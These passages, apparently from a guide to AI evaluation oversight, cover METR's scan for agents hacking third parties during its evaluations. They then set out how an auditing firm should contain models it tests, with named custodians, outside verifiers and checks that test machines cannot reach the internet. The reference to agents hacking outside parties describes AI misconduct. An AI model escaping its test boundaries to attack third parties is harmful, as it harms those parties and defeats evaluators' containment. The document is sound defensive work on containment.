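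METR scanned its own evaluations after the summer's incidents and reported on 31 August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It called the scan an initial one, and like Anthropic's first search, it may have missed incidents. Another organisation should repeat a sample of the scan and test METR's containment boundaries directly. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. That body could make such outside checks a condition of accreditation.

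Whenever possible, an auditor should run models in the developer's environment, so that there is no second set of boundaries to maintain. If Ines's firm needs its own environment, for instance to keep the developer from watching its tests, the firm becomes an operator. It then needs a named custodian and a verifier from outside its testing team, as the contractor does in Range 7. Ines can't audit that environment herself. Before Marta's company sends the firm a model, Joel should try to reach the internet from every machine that will run it. The company should send the model only after all of those attempts have failed.
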